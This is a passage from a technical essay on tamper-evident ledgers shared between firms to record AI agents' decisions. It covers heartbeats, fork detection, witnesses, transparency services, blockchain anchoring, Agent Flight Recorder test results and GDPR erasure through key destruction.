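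The bank raises an alarm when its newest heartbeat is too old. The limit has to be at least 32 seconds, because the insurer signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds and each one can take up to 22 seconds to arrive, even on a healthy network. If the recorder signs each heartbeat when a sync starts, the first hop takes only 1 second and the limit falls to 22 seconds.

The heartbeats need a signature because the repair network passes them on. Without one, the repair network could discard A8 and tell the bank that the insurer had been idle. It can still delay or drop signed heartbeats, which the bank will notice, but it cannot forge them. Heartbeats also make it harder for the insurer to backdate entries. If the insurer signed at 12:00:10 that its last entry was A7, it will struggle to explain an A8 dated 12:00:05. The insurer can still sign a false number or sign different numbers for different readers,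 and readers can expose the latter only by comparing what they received.

The bank can now improve its rule for large payments. Instead of waiting 22 seconds, it can wait until it has heartbeats from the insurer and the repair network that are later than the payment instruction, and every entry up to the numbers in those heartbeats. When the network is working normally, this takes about as long as before. During a network split, the heartbeats do not arrive, and the bank must choose between paying late and paying without this check. The CAP theorem describes this choice, here applied to one payment. The bank should record which option it chose.

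The rule compares times from different clocks. The formal definitions refer to an ideal global time that, as Viotti and Vukolić explain, no process can read while the system is running. If the firms' clocks may differ by up to 2 seconds, a heartbeat that the repair network dates one second after the instruction may have been sent before it, so the bank should wait for a heartbeat dated more than 2 seconds after the instruction.

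No published ledger for AI agents appears to combine delta consistency with version vectors. A firm that wanted both would have to build the combination from known parts, most of them decades old. Some recent systems have related features. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of software-writing agents, divides its ledger into hash-linked segments. Each segment's summary contains the hash of its last entry and cursors that mark how far the recorder has read from each source, so that it can resume without losing events. The cursors do a similar job to a version vector. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, gathers events from a cluster of machines through a collector and removes duplicates afterwards. A collector suits a single operator well, but firms in a dispute would have to agree on who runs it.

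### What a decision could have depended on

An investigator can tell from a replica's contents which entries an agent could have read, but not which ones it did read. If the bank's replica held A7, B6 and C2 when its agent made a later payment, the agent may still have read none of them.

An investigator who looked only at the insurer's replica could also make the opposite mistake, wrongly concluding that the insurer could not have known about the estimate. The repair network's estimate reached the insurer's agent as a direct message, probably in a fraction of a second. The copy of B1 travelled separately and could have taken several seconds more. When the insurer's recorder wrote A3, its replica may not yet have held B1, even though A3 records the receipt of the message that B1 describes.

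Hu and colleagues say that a later operation causally depends on an earlier one if the same client performed both, if the later one read a value that the earlier one wrote, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Viotti and Vukolić point out that "potential causality" is the accurate term, because the earlier operation may not have influenced the later one. They also describe a 2012 proposal by Peter Bailis and others to track only the dependencies that an application declares, which are fewer and take less space to store.

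A recorder can store the version vector of the replica at the moment the agent consulted it, which sets an upper limit on what the agent could have learned from the ledger. It can also store the hashes of the entries and messages that the agent actually received as input. For A3 and A4, these hashes would include that of the repair network's message even if the vector did not yet cover B1. Neither record shows which input influenced the model.

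The same information is useful before an agent acts. *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes giving a version to every fact a task relies on and checking the versions just before an action takes effect. The check distinguishes between unchanged facts, changes that leave the result valid, and changes that invalidate it. If the repair network corrected its estimate from €24,000 to €2,400 while the insurer's agent was preparing the payment, the check should stop the payment. If the network only corrected the spelling of the driver's name, the payment could probably go ahead.

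If nobody recorded a dependency, an investigator may have to infer it. *Soei* builds a graph of agents, tasks and files from its ledger and labels the inferred links. Each has a confidence level and a list of the events that support it, so a reader can check the raw evidence. For example, an investigator might infer that B1 answered A2 because both mention the same claim, but the repair network could dispute it.

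### Citing an entry in another segment

A citation makes the order of two entries much harder to dispute. When the insurer's agent asks for an estimate, it sends the hash of A2 with the request. The repair network's recorder copies that hash into B1 and signs the entry. Since nobody could have known the hash before A2 existed, B1 must be later than A2. The Flight Recorder's delegation field and the citations in Du and Chen's system both work this way.

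The argument fails if the repair network can guess the exact text of A2 and everything else that goes into the hash, because it could then compute the hash in advance. A random number in each entry prevents this, unless the insurer reveals the number early.

Citations preserve the order of entries even if the clocks are wrong. Suppose the repair network's clock runs five minutes slow, so that A2 is stamped 11:00 and B1, which answers it, is stamped 10:56. An investigator who sorts the entries by time will see the answer before the question. Because B1 cites A2, the investigator can tell that B1 came later and that the clock is wrong.

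If A3 also cites B1, and C1 cites A4, the six original entries fall into one sequence without any consensus:

A1 → A2 → B1 → A3 → A4 → C1

Three of these arrows are citations (A2 to B1, B1 to A3 and A4 to C1), and the other two come from the numbering of segment A. If the repair network's next entry, B2, concerns another customer and no other entry cites it, then B2 is later than B1 but has no order relative to A3, A4 or C1. A common log would put B2 somewhere in the sequence, and an investigator might read meaning into its position.

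Citations fix the order in which the firms wrote their entries but do not show that they wrote them promptly. Two cooperating firms could invent an entire exchange a week later, complete with citations, unless heartbeats or copies held by somebody else contradict the record.

Because the segments travel separately, the bank's replica may receive B1 before A2. Causal consistency, a stricter guarantee than PRAM, would require the replica to hide B1 until A2 arrives, so that no reader sees an answer without its question. On a healthy network, B1 would still become visible within its own time limit, because the insurer wrote A2 before the repair network wrote B1, and A2's 22-second limit therefore runs out first.

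A ledger that has to serve as evidence should not hide B1 while A2 is missing, because the insurer could then keep B1 out of sight by refusing to release A2. B1 is the repair network's proof that it quoted €2,400. A replica should therefore show B1 as soon as it has checked it, and report A2 as missing.

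## How conflicting copies are exposed

Copying segments between firms works well as long as each firm sends everyone the same entries. Suppose that after the dispute begins, the bank writes two versions of entry C3, which describes the checks it made before paying the €24,000, and doesn't send everyone the same one.

| Recipient | Content of C3 |
|---|---|
| Insurer | Before paying, the bank queried the estimate with the repair network, which confirmed it |
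| Repair network | Before paying, the bank queried the amount with the insurer, which confirmed it |

Each firm reads that the bank was careful and the other firm is to blame. The bank has forked its log, an act also called equivocation.

Version vectors don't reveal the fork, because they list only the number of the last entry in each segment. The insurer's and the repair network's replicas both end at C3, so when they connect, their vectors match for segment C and neither sends its copy of C3. The hash chains also pass every check, because both versions of C3 contain the correct hash of C2. The bank also needs two versions of every later entry, but a program can easily write them.

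Jacob and Hartenstein (2024), in *Logical Clocks and Monotonicity for Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types*, explain why vectors fail here. A vector works only if each writer uses each number once, and a reader cannot check this alone. Equivocation is harder to handle than other kinds of dishonesty because each version is valid by itself. If a replica receives both versions, the one it keeps may depend on which arrived first. By contrast, any reader can reject a malformed message, and if the bank withholds an entry from one firm, the other firms can pass it on, as they would after a network fault.

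### Proof from two signatures

The remedy is to pair each number in the vector with a signed head. The insurer's vector would then contain the number 3 for segment C, the hash of the segment at that length, and the bank's signature on both. The repair network's vector would contain the same number with a different hash. Writing sign(…) for the bank's signature, the two firms together hold

- sign(segment C, length 3, hash h)
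- sign(segment C, length 3, hash h′), where h ≠ h′

An append-only log has only one hash at each length, so an honest recorder never signs two different hashes for the same length. Anyone with the bank's public key can check both signatures and see that the hashes differ. A court could do this without reading C3, trusting either firm or asking the bank for anything.

The extra data is modest. A typical modern signature takes 64 bytes and a hash takes 32, so adding both to a 16-byte vector entry brings it to 112 bytes. For a ledger with a thousand segments, each vector grows from 16 KB to about 112 KB.

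The two heads prove only that someone with the bank's key signed two histories. That is misconduct unless the bank can show that a thief used the key or that its recorder restarted from an old backup, and the bank should have to explain either event. The heads don't show which version of C3 is true, if either is.

Readers will often hold heads of different lengths. Suppose the insurer has the bank's head at length 5 and the repair network has one at length 3. They can ask the bank for a consistency proof, but if it doesn't reply, its system could just be down. The insurer's own replica contains C4, C5 and the hash that C4 builds on. The insurer can use these to show, without the bank's help, that the head at length 5 rests on a different C3 from the one the repair network received.

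To avoid signing two versions of C3, the bank might hide the entry from the repair network and keep sending it heads of length 2. Including the time in each head, as a heartbeat does, exposes this too. A head of length 3 signed at 12:00 contradicts one of length 2 signed at 12:05, because an append-only log never gets shorter.

This evidence is useless until somebody holds both heads. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a draft format for signed records of agents' actions, Toraman states that a chain signed by its own issuer does not reveal a fork unless an outside witness or service is involved. Du and Chen include equivocation among the attacks they consider, and in their design the vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same signed root. A fork could not go undetected for long under that arrangement, but the parties first need a reliable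 way to get the same root.

### Forks that can never rejoin

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) studies a similar problem for shared files. SUNDR is a network file system whose users don't trust the server that stores their data. The paper gives the example of Debian, a free operating system. An intruder took over Debian's main servers in 2003, and the administrators had to freeze development for several days while they looked for damage.

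In the simplest form of the design, the server keeps a list of every read and write, and each user signs the entire list up to their own latest operation. Before doing anything else, a user's software downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that the user's previous operation is still there. The server cannot forge an operation, but it can omit other users' latest operations. The real system saves space by having each user sign a hash of their files and a version vector that counts everyone's operations.

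Suppose a hosting company stores a shared ledger for the insurer and the bank in this way, and hides one of the insurer's operations from the bank:

| Step | Signer | Insurer's count | Bank's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurer | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bank | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Insurer | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Insurer | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Bank, unaware of step 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither of the last two vectors is ahead of the other. This would be normal between separate segments, because the firms write without waiting for one another. But an honest SUNDR server puts all operations in a single order, so each new vector should be ahead of every earlier one, and a pair like this reveals an attack. If the hosting company now shows the insurer anything the bank does, the insurer's software will notice. To maintain the deception, the company has to permanently keep each firm from seeing the other's new operations.

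Li and colleagues call this property fork consistency. If the insurer accepts an operation by the bank, then both firms had the same correct view of the files at least until the bank performed it. Li and colleagues argue that no system can guarantee more without a trusted party online. If the insurer writes something and disconnects, and the bank connects later without knowing that the insurer had connected, the server can drop the insurer's change and the bank cannot tell.

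SUNDR therefore guarantees detection only if users see each other's later operations or communicate directly. If they never do, the fork can last indefinitely. A "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates a single file every five seconds, can limit this. Users who all see its updates know that any fork between them began within the last five seconds. A regulator or trade body could run such a box for the three firms.

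The firms could also get some of SUNDR's protection by copying the latest heads they hold from other segments into their own entries. If the repair network's next entry, B7, included the bank's head for C3, the insurer would discover the fork as soon as it received B7. To hide the fork, the bank would have to block all communication between the other two firms, not just conversations about segment C.

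SUNDR detects attacks but does not repair the damage. Users who discover a fork may hold two diverging copies of their files that someone has to reconcile. A decision ledger should keep both versions, since the difference between them is evidence.

### Witnesses that collect signed heads

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, gave the task of comparing heads to particular participants. Each computer in their system, called a node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Several other nodes act as its witnesses. If the bank ran such a node, its log would be checked as follows:

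1. The bank logs each message it sends and attaches a signed head that covers the new entry.
2. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message and replies with a signed head of its own log.
3. The receiver forwards the bank's head to the bank's witnesses.
4. Every so often, each witness takes the oldest and newest heads it has from the bank and demands all the entries between them.
5. If the bank has kept a single log, those entries form one chain that matches every other head the witness holds. If the bank has forked its log, at least one head won't fit, and the witness can prove this to anyone.

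A receiver that colludes with the bank might not forward the heads it receives. So when witnesses check a log, they also look for heads received from other nodes and forward each one to the witnesses of the node that signed it.

If the bank does not hand over its entries, it may be hiding a fork or it may have lost its connection. Haeberlen and colleagues treat such a node as suspected until it answers, and as exposed only when there is proof against it. Other nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node, which gives it a reason to answer.

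PeerReview makes two guarantees:

- Completeness: if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one of the faulty nodes involved. Every honest node also permanently suspects a node that never acknowledges an honest node's message.
- Accuracy: no honest node ever exposes another honest node or suspects it forever.

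Completeness here means that misbehaviour gets caught, not that a log contains every action.

The guarantees assume that messages between honest nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying, and that each node or at least one of its witnesses is honest. The second assumption becomes expensive in large systems. If up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be dishonest, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain that one of them is honest. Haeberlen and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if the designers accept a small risk. With N nodes, a dishonest fraction φ and a probability P that some node somewhere has only dishonest witnesses, the number needed is

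ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

For the same 1,000 nodes and a risk of 0.1%, the formula gives six witnesses per node. It assumes that dishonest nodes are scattered at random, so six witnesses owned by the same parent company would offer much less protection.

PeerReview's witnesses also replay each log through a reference copy of the node's software to see whether the node behaved correctly. Exact replay is usually impossible for an agent built on a commercial language model, but the fork check doesn't need it.

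A fault can be detected only after it has affected an honest node. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability alone is not enough where faults do irreversible damage, such as when a cash machine pays out money it shouldn't. They also suggest that fear of exposure may make some operators more careful, but they did not measure this.

### Hash-linked logs as clocks

A logical clock is a rule for labelling events so that labels reflect which events could have influenced which. Version vectors are one example. Jacob and Hartenstein look for clocks that still work when some nodes are dishonest, which computer scientists call Byzantine. Their answer is to identify each entry by a hash that covers both its content and the identifiers of the entries directly before it:

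id(e) = H(e, identifiers of the entries directly before e)

The two versions of C3 now have different identifiers, so a replica that receives both keeps both, as it would for entries by two different writers. The order of arrival no longer matters, and honest replicas end up with the same entries whatever the bank does. The fork appears as two branches from C2, which are evidence against the bank because it is supposed to write a single sequence.

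The method is already widely used. Jacob and Hartenstein find it in systems including Matrix, a messaging protocol with more than 100 million users on over 100,000 servers. Unlike vectors, the method's labels also don't grow as more writers join. However, comparing two hashes doesn't show how far apart two replicas are. Unless one entry directly follows the other, a replica has to fetch the history between them to determine which came first. A ledger can reasonably use both methods, with numbers to find missing entries and hashes to detect forks.

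Jacob and Hartenstein assume that the honest replicas can reach one another, directly or through other honest replicas, even if the network loses or delays some messages. If the insurer and the repair network could communicate only through the bank, each might hold a different branch and never learn of the other's.

### Getting every reader to see the same head

SUNDR, PeerReview and hash-linked logs all depend on honest participants staying in contact, which they may not do during a dispute. The insurer's lawyers might well tell it to stop sharing data with the repair network just when the bank has most to gain from a fork. An outside party can then help by collecting or publishing the log heads.

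| Method | How a fork comes to light | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between readers | Readers on different branches compare heads | No outside party, but honest readers must be in contact |
| Witnesses | Honest witnesses refuse to countersign a conflicting head | Enough of the witnesses |
| Transparency service | Someone reads the service's list and finds both heads | The service, or auditors who check it |
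| Timestamp authority | Someone collects both timestamped heads | The authority, but only about the time |
| Public blockchain | A reader's head fails to match the published one | The chain's continued operation, and whoever supplied the address |

A witness can do much less work than PeerReview requires. It remembers the last head it countersigned for the bank and signs a head for a longer log only if the bank supplies a valid consistency proof. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, two conflicting heads need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, the bank needs one dishonest witness to support a fork if the threshold is three, and three if it is four. But with a threshold of four, readers can't accept new heads if two witnesses are offline. The bank's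 recorder can keep writing in the meantime, unlike in a common log that needs a majority for every entry.

### Transparency services under RFC 9943

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published as RFC 9943, sets out a standard for transparency services. The standard covers records about software supply chains, such as lists of components and test results, but is designed to work for other kinds of statement too. The page for the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* group lists 39 related documents, many of them individual drafts on recording what AI agents do.

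The bank would sign each ledger head and submit it to a service. If the signature is valid and the head meets the service's admission rules, the service adds the signed head to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the head is in the log. A reader can check the receipt offline.

A receipt by itself does not rule out a fork. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to register several statements about the same thing, so the bank could register both heads for C3 and get a valid receipt for each. The insurer would find the second head only if it looked up everything the bank had registered about segment C. A service could instead refuse to accept two heads of the same length from one issuer. The standard permits such rules but leaves them to each service.

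The service might also fork its own log. RFC 9943 requires a data structure that prevents this. It lists trusted hardware, consensus and cryptographic evidence as possible protections but doesn't prescribe one. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. Readers have to trust the key of at least one service that issued a receipt, and it helps if auditors regularly check that service. The bank can also register a head with several services, so that a reader who checks all the receipts needs only one of those services to be honest.

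A service also cannot force the bank to register anything. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust, much as browsers do with certificates. If the repair network did this, the bank would gain nothing by sending it an unregistered C3. Receipts also don't guarantee that a service's history is permanent. If someone steals the service's signing key, the standard allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there.

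### Timestamps and blockchains

A timestamp authority prevents the bank from backdating C3 but offers limited protection against forks. It does not compare hashes, so it will timestamp both versions. Once somebody has found the two versions, the authority's signatures help prove when the bank made each one.

A public blockchain gives readers a common place to look. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the recorder groups entries into batches. It computes a Merkle root M for each batch and combines it with the previous published value:

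R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

The recorder sends R_t to a small program on the chain, which stores it with the batch number, the sender's address and the time. A missing batch shows up because the next value no longer matches. If the sender publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The firms don't need to agree beforehand on whom to trust with the hashes, but readers still need to know which program and which sender to look up. The recorder's operator tells them this separately, for example in a signed notice. A dishonest bank could give the insurer one address and the repair network another, and publish a different branch at each. To prevent this, the firms need to agree on the address beforehand, perhaps in their contract.

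Layer-2 networks, which process transactions themselves and settle them on Ethereum, are cheaper to use, but many rely on a single computer to put transactions in order. If that computer leaves out the bank's submissions, the bank can usually send them through Ethereum instead. A failure delays new anchors but does not affect old ones.

### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

In September 2026 Bindschaedler and colleagues reported tests of their prototype, which was about 1,500 lines of Python. They compared five versions, each adding one layer: a plain log, the eight-field entries, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries, and anchoring. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions by editing, deleting or reordering entries, or by forking the log.

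| Attack | Plain log or eight fields | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate means that the chain caught changes at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry stores its hash. There were no false alarms. Eight of the positions were spread through the log, and the other two were the last two entries. If the researchers had tested every position, the detection rate would have been 99.99%, so the 90% is a poor guide to how often a chain fails in practice. It also applies only to attackers who don't recompute the later hashes.

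Merkle batches caught changes to the last entry because the recorder had already stored the hashes of that entry's batch. This works only if the attacker cannot also replace those hashes. The last batch was complete because the log's 10,000 entries divide evenly into batches of 100. In a log of 10,050 entries, the last 50 would still be in an open batch.

To test forks, the researchers anchored one branch, recorded a second with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the anchored values. Hash functions made a mismatch practically certain. They conclude that forks are undetectable without anchoring, which is true for a reader who sees only one branch. Two readers who compare signed heads can detect a fork without a blockchain, but none of the five versions included this comparison.

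The speed results are good. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log, which took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. The paper describes the full system's totals as the overhead, although they include what the plain log already used. The slowest 1% of entries took around 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch, but even that delay is short for an agent.

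To estimate the price of anchoring, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the gas they used, which is Ethereum's unit for computing work. They then projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries:

| Entries per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor, at one entry a second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
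| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The bank can still choose between two branches until it anchors one of them, so a cautious reader should not rely on C3 until an anchor covers it.

These costs are projections. The researchers assumed that one ether is worth $2,500, and the 3,000-fold gap between the two networks is just the ratio of the gas prices they chose. The cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries, so a busy firm can limit it by publishing at fixed times. At these prices, an anchor every ten minutes would cost about $990 a day on Ethereum and 33 cents on the layer-2 network. Cost is therefore a serious objection to anchoring directly on Ethereum, but a weak one to using a layer-2 network.

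Most of the tests used an artificial stream of tool calls. The only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, which produced 38 events in total and no delegations or approvals, the events that matter most between firms. The researchers also wrote both the simulated incidents and the searches used to investigate them. For one incident, a text search of the plain log for delegations returned 13 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the delegation field returned just that one. A mature audit product might have done better than the text search.

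The largest omission is a comparison with other ways of publishing heads. The researchers did not test witnesses, signed digests, timestamp authorities or a transparency log, so their results cannot show whether a blockchain is worth using for firms that could agree on a witness. They also did not test an operator that delays its anchors until it knows which branch suits it. They list such delays among the system's limits and suggest that an outside party check whether anchors arrive on time.

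## Permanent records, erasure and confidentiality

The methods described so far make entries hard to remove, and many entries describe people. This conflicts with the GDPR's limit on retention (Article 5) and its right to erasure (Article 17), which the driver can use in several situations, such as when the insurer no longer needs the data.

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) finalised its advice on blockchains, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot excuse a failure to erase personal data by saying that its technology makes erasure impossible. It also cannot assume that the lifetime of the blockchain is a suitable retention period. It has to plan for erasure when it designs the system, and if it doesn't, it may have to delete the whole chain. A ledger copied between three firms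 raises much the same problems even without a blockchain, and the GDPR applies to both.

Correcting an entry is easier than erasing it. The EDPB accepts that a later transaction can sometimes cancel an earlier one, even though the earlier one stays visible. Append-only logs already handle mistakes this way. But some corrections require erasing the wrong data, which an extra entry doesn't do.

### Destroying a key instead of an entry

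The usual answer is to keep the personal data out of the log. The data go into a payload, which the recorder encrypts and stores elsewhere, and the log holds only the payload's hash. For the driver's payment, it works like this:

1. The recorder assembles the payload of A4, with the driver's name, claim number, bank account and the amount.
2. It hashes the payload and writes the hash into A4, next to the time and the name of the payment tool.
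3. It encrypts the payload and puts the result in a separate database.
4. It adds A4 to the hash chain or tree as usual.
5. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the key.

| | Before the insurer destroys the key | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Readable with the key | Unreadable |
| Entry A4 (time, tool, payload hash) | Readable | Unchanged |
| Inclusion and consistency proofs | Valid | Still valid |
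| Proof that the amount was €24,000 | Available from the insurer | Available only from someone who kept a copy of the payload |

The proofs remain valid because they cover the hash, not the encrypted payload. The EDPB describes the desired result as a transaction that has lost all its meaning and remains only so that others can check the integrity of the rest.

Destroying a key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. The insurer has to destroy any backups of the key as well. If it keeps them for 30 days, the erasure takes 30 days to become final.

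*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for agents that clears the encrypted payloads in its log but keeps the rows. The gateway marks the old rows as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that more often means destroying keys. Clearing the payloads does not remove them from backups of the database, where anyone with the gateway's master key could still read them.

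Encrypted payloads should stay outside the log. The EDPB points out that destroying a key protects data only until someone breaks the algorithm, and that even perfect encryption will eventually become outdated if the chain lasts forever. An insurer can delete an encrypted file from a database but not from everyone's copy of an append-only log.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

Anyone with a hash can test a guess at the original data by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though reversing the hash is infeasible. Suppose a former employee of the repair network has a copy of segment A and knows the driver's details and the insurer's payload format, so that only the amount is missing. Counting cents, there are 2.5 million possible amounts up to €25,000, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in seconds. Destroying the key doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack doesn't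 use the encrypted payload.

A full eight-field payload is harder to guess because it includes details such as the bank's confirmation. That protection is accidental, and it disappears if the recorder hashes a short field by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe hashing the payload but do not mention adding random data to it.

The remedy is to add a long random value r, often called a salt, before hashing:

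payload hash = H(r ‖ payload)

The recorder picks a new 256-bit r for each entry and encrypts it together with the payload. The former employee would also have to guess r, which is infeasible. When the insurer destroys the key, r becomes unreadable too, and the hash left in A4 is useless to anyone without another copy of r. The EDPB says unsalted hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.

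The EDPB's advice on salted hashes is not entirely consistent. It lists a keyed hash, which uses a secret key in a similar way, among the better forms in which to put personal data on a blockchain, but later advises against registering hashed data there at all. It treats perfectly hiding commitments most favourably. Such a commitment is a value that fits every possible payload equally well, so after the insurer deletes the original data and the random value, even unlimited computing power could not recover the payload. However, the commitment binds the insurer only as long as a certain calculation stays infeasible. If computers become powerful enough to perform it, the insurer could claim that A4 had recorded a different amount, though the driver's data would remain private.

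Random values also make it harder to check whether two firms recorded the same estimate. If the insurer and the repair network each hash the same estimate with their own r, the hashes in A3 and B1 will differ. The repair network can solve this by sending its r with the estimate so that both firms use the same one, but then both firms have to delete that value.

### Metadata and other firms' copies

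A random value protects only the payload. After the insurer destroys the key, A4 still shows that the insurer's agent used the payment tool at a particular second. Someone who has seen the driver's bank statement may be able to match it to A4. The EDPB warns that event logs, receipts and similar traces can be personal data if they allow someone to identify a person, even indirectly.

Citations make this worse because they still link the six entries about the claim after the payloads are gone. Anyone who can still read one of the payloads can tell who the other five entries are about. Search labels, such as the largest payment in each branch of a tree, also remain because the log's hashes cover them.

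The bank will probably be the last to delete its records. EU anti-money-laundering rules, which the EDPB cites, require covered firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The bank may therefore have to keep C1, which cites A4, readable long after the insurer has destroyed its key.

The bank must be able to read both B1 and A3 to check one against the other before it pays, and it may store what it reads. Destroying the key would make the other firms' encrypted copies unreadable, but it would not affect copies stored in readable form. The firms therefore need a contract that sets deletion dates for shared payloads and any keys they have exchanged. The EDPB expects organisations to have measures for deleting copies held by other parties where effective erasure requires it.

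Whether the leftover entry is still personal data may depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The bank can connect A4 to the driver through C1, but a hosting company that stores segment A and knows nothing else about the driver perhaps cannot. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB has adopted this relative approach in draft guidelines. Its blockchain guidelines, adopted on the same day, state without this qualification that a salted or keyed hash of personal data is itself personal data.

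The law may also change. MLex reports that the European Commission has proposed a relative definition of personal data, and that the EDPB and the EU's privacy supervisor strongly urged member states to reject it. Until this is settled, a firm would be unwise to assume that its leftover hashes are anonymous. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

### Showing an auditor one entry

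Encryption also lets the insurer show an auditor some payloads and keep the rest confidential. In the Agent Flight Recorder, a master secret produces a key for each batch of entries, and the batch key produces a key for each entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues use HKDF, a standard function that derives keys from a secret and always gives the same output for the same input:

- batch key: K_t = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
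- entry key: k_t,i = HKDF(K_t, entry i)

Suppose A1 to A4 are in a batch with 96 entries about other customers. The insurer gives the auditor the entry keys for A3 and A4. The auditor decrypts the two payloads, hashes them, compares the results with the hashes in the log and checks the inclusion proofs. Since HKDF cannot feasibly be run backwards, the auditor can't work out the batch key or read the other 98 payloads.

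This protection depends on the insurer handing over the right keys. If a court orders it to produce the batch key, whoever receives that key can read all 100 payloads. Anyone who receives the master secret can read the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design supports selective disclosure in a cooperative audit but not under compulsion. They suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might help in future. The insurer could then prove that a payment was within its agent's limit without revealing who received it.

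The key hierarchy also makes erasure difficult. Deleting the entry key for A4 does not make its payload unreadable, because the insurer can derive the key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key material. To erase the driver's four payloads, the insurer would have to re-encrypt the other 96 under a new key before destroying the old batch key. Even then, the insurer could derive the old batch key again for as long as the master secret exists.

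Using a separate random key for each payload avoids the problem. The keys for a million entries take up only 32 MB at 32 bytes each. The insurer could encrypt all the keys for one driver's payloads with another key specific to that driver. It could still give an auditor the key to a single payload, and could erase everything about the driver by destroying the driver's key, provided it had kept no other copies. An entry about two people, such as both drivers in a collision, would need a rule for what happens when only one of them asks for erasure.

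An auditor also has to know which payloads to ask for. Descriptive metadata helps, but it also identifies people. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an audit trail "contains the sensitive data it aims to protect". They suggest giving auditors broad access to metadata about rules and decisions, which the operator would always retain, and letting only people investigating an incident see the content. Splitting access this way is sensible, but "always retained" is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's view that metadata can be personal data and needs a retention period as well.

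### Deleting entries and proving it was allowed

Destroying keys leaves every entry and its metadata in place. To remove the entries themselves, an operator can use the labels in Crosby and Wallach's history tree, a method they call safe deletion. Suppose each of the insurer's first eight entries is labelled with the last year the insurer must keep it, and each node above is labelled with the later of the two years below it. The insurer must keep A1 to A4 until 2033 and A5 to A8, which are routine messages, until 2027.

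In 2028 the insurer deletes A5 to A8 and keeps only the hash N5–8 with its label. If an auditor then asks for A6, the insurer shows that N5–8 belongs to the signed head and that its label is 2027, so the auditor knows the insurer was allowed to delete A6. Crosby and Wallach's prototype took 14 seconds to prune a log of 4 million events this way.

The proof depends on the labels being correct, so if the insurer gave an embarrassing entry too early a year, somebody has to notice before the entry is deleted. After the deletion, the insurer can also no longer connect some old heads to later ones, such as a head the repair network holds from when the log had six entries. The repair network should therefore ask for a consistency proof to a newer head before the deletion date.

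| | Destroying a key | Safe deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What goes | The payload | Entries and their metadata |
| What stays | The entry and the payload's hash | A hash and a label for each deleted stretch |
| What an auditor can verify | The entry existed and nobody has changed it | The agreed rule allowed the deletion |
| What it suits | One person's request | A fixed schedule |

The recorder fixes each label when it writes the entry, so the method suits scheduled deletion better than deletion on request. If the driver wins a right to erasure in 2029, the label on A4 will still be 2033. More worryingly, if someone complains about A6 in 2027, its label won't change either, so the insurer can delete the entry in 2028 with a valid proof that the rule allowed it. An operator could reasonably use both methods, destroying keys when individuals ask and deleting whole stretches of old entries later,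 as long as it checks for open disputes first.

### What a claimant needs to keep

Suppose the insurer's agent had instead refused the driver's claim because it misread the policy, and the driver discovers the mistake two years later. If the insurer has destroyed the key, the log still proves that its agent made a decision at a certain time, but no longer proves what the decision was or why the agent made it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note the same result when an operator loses its payloads by accident.

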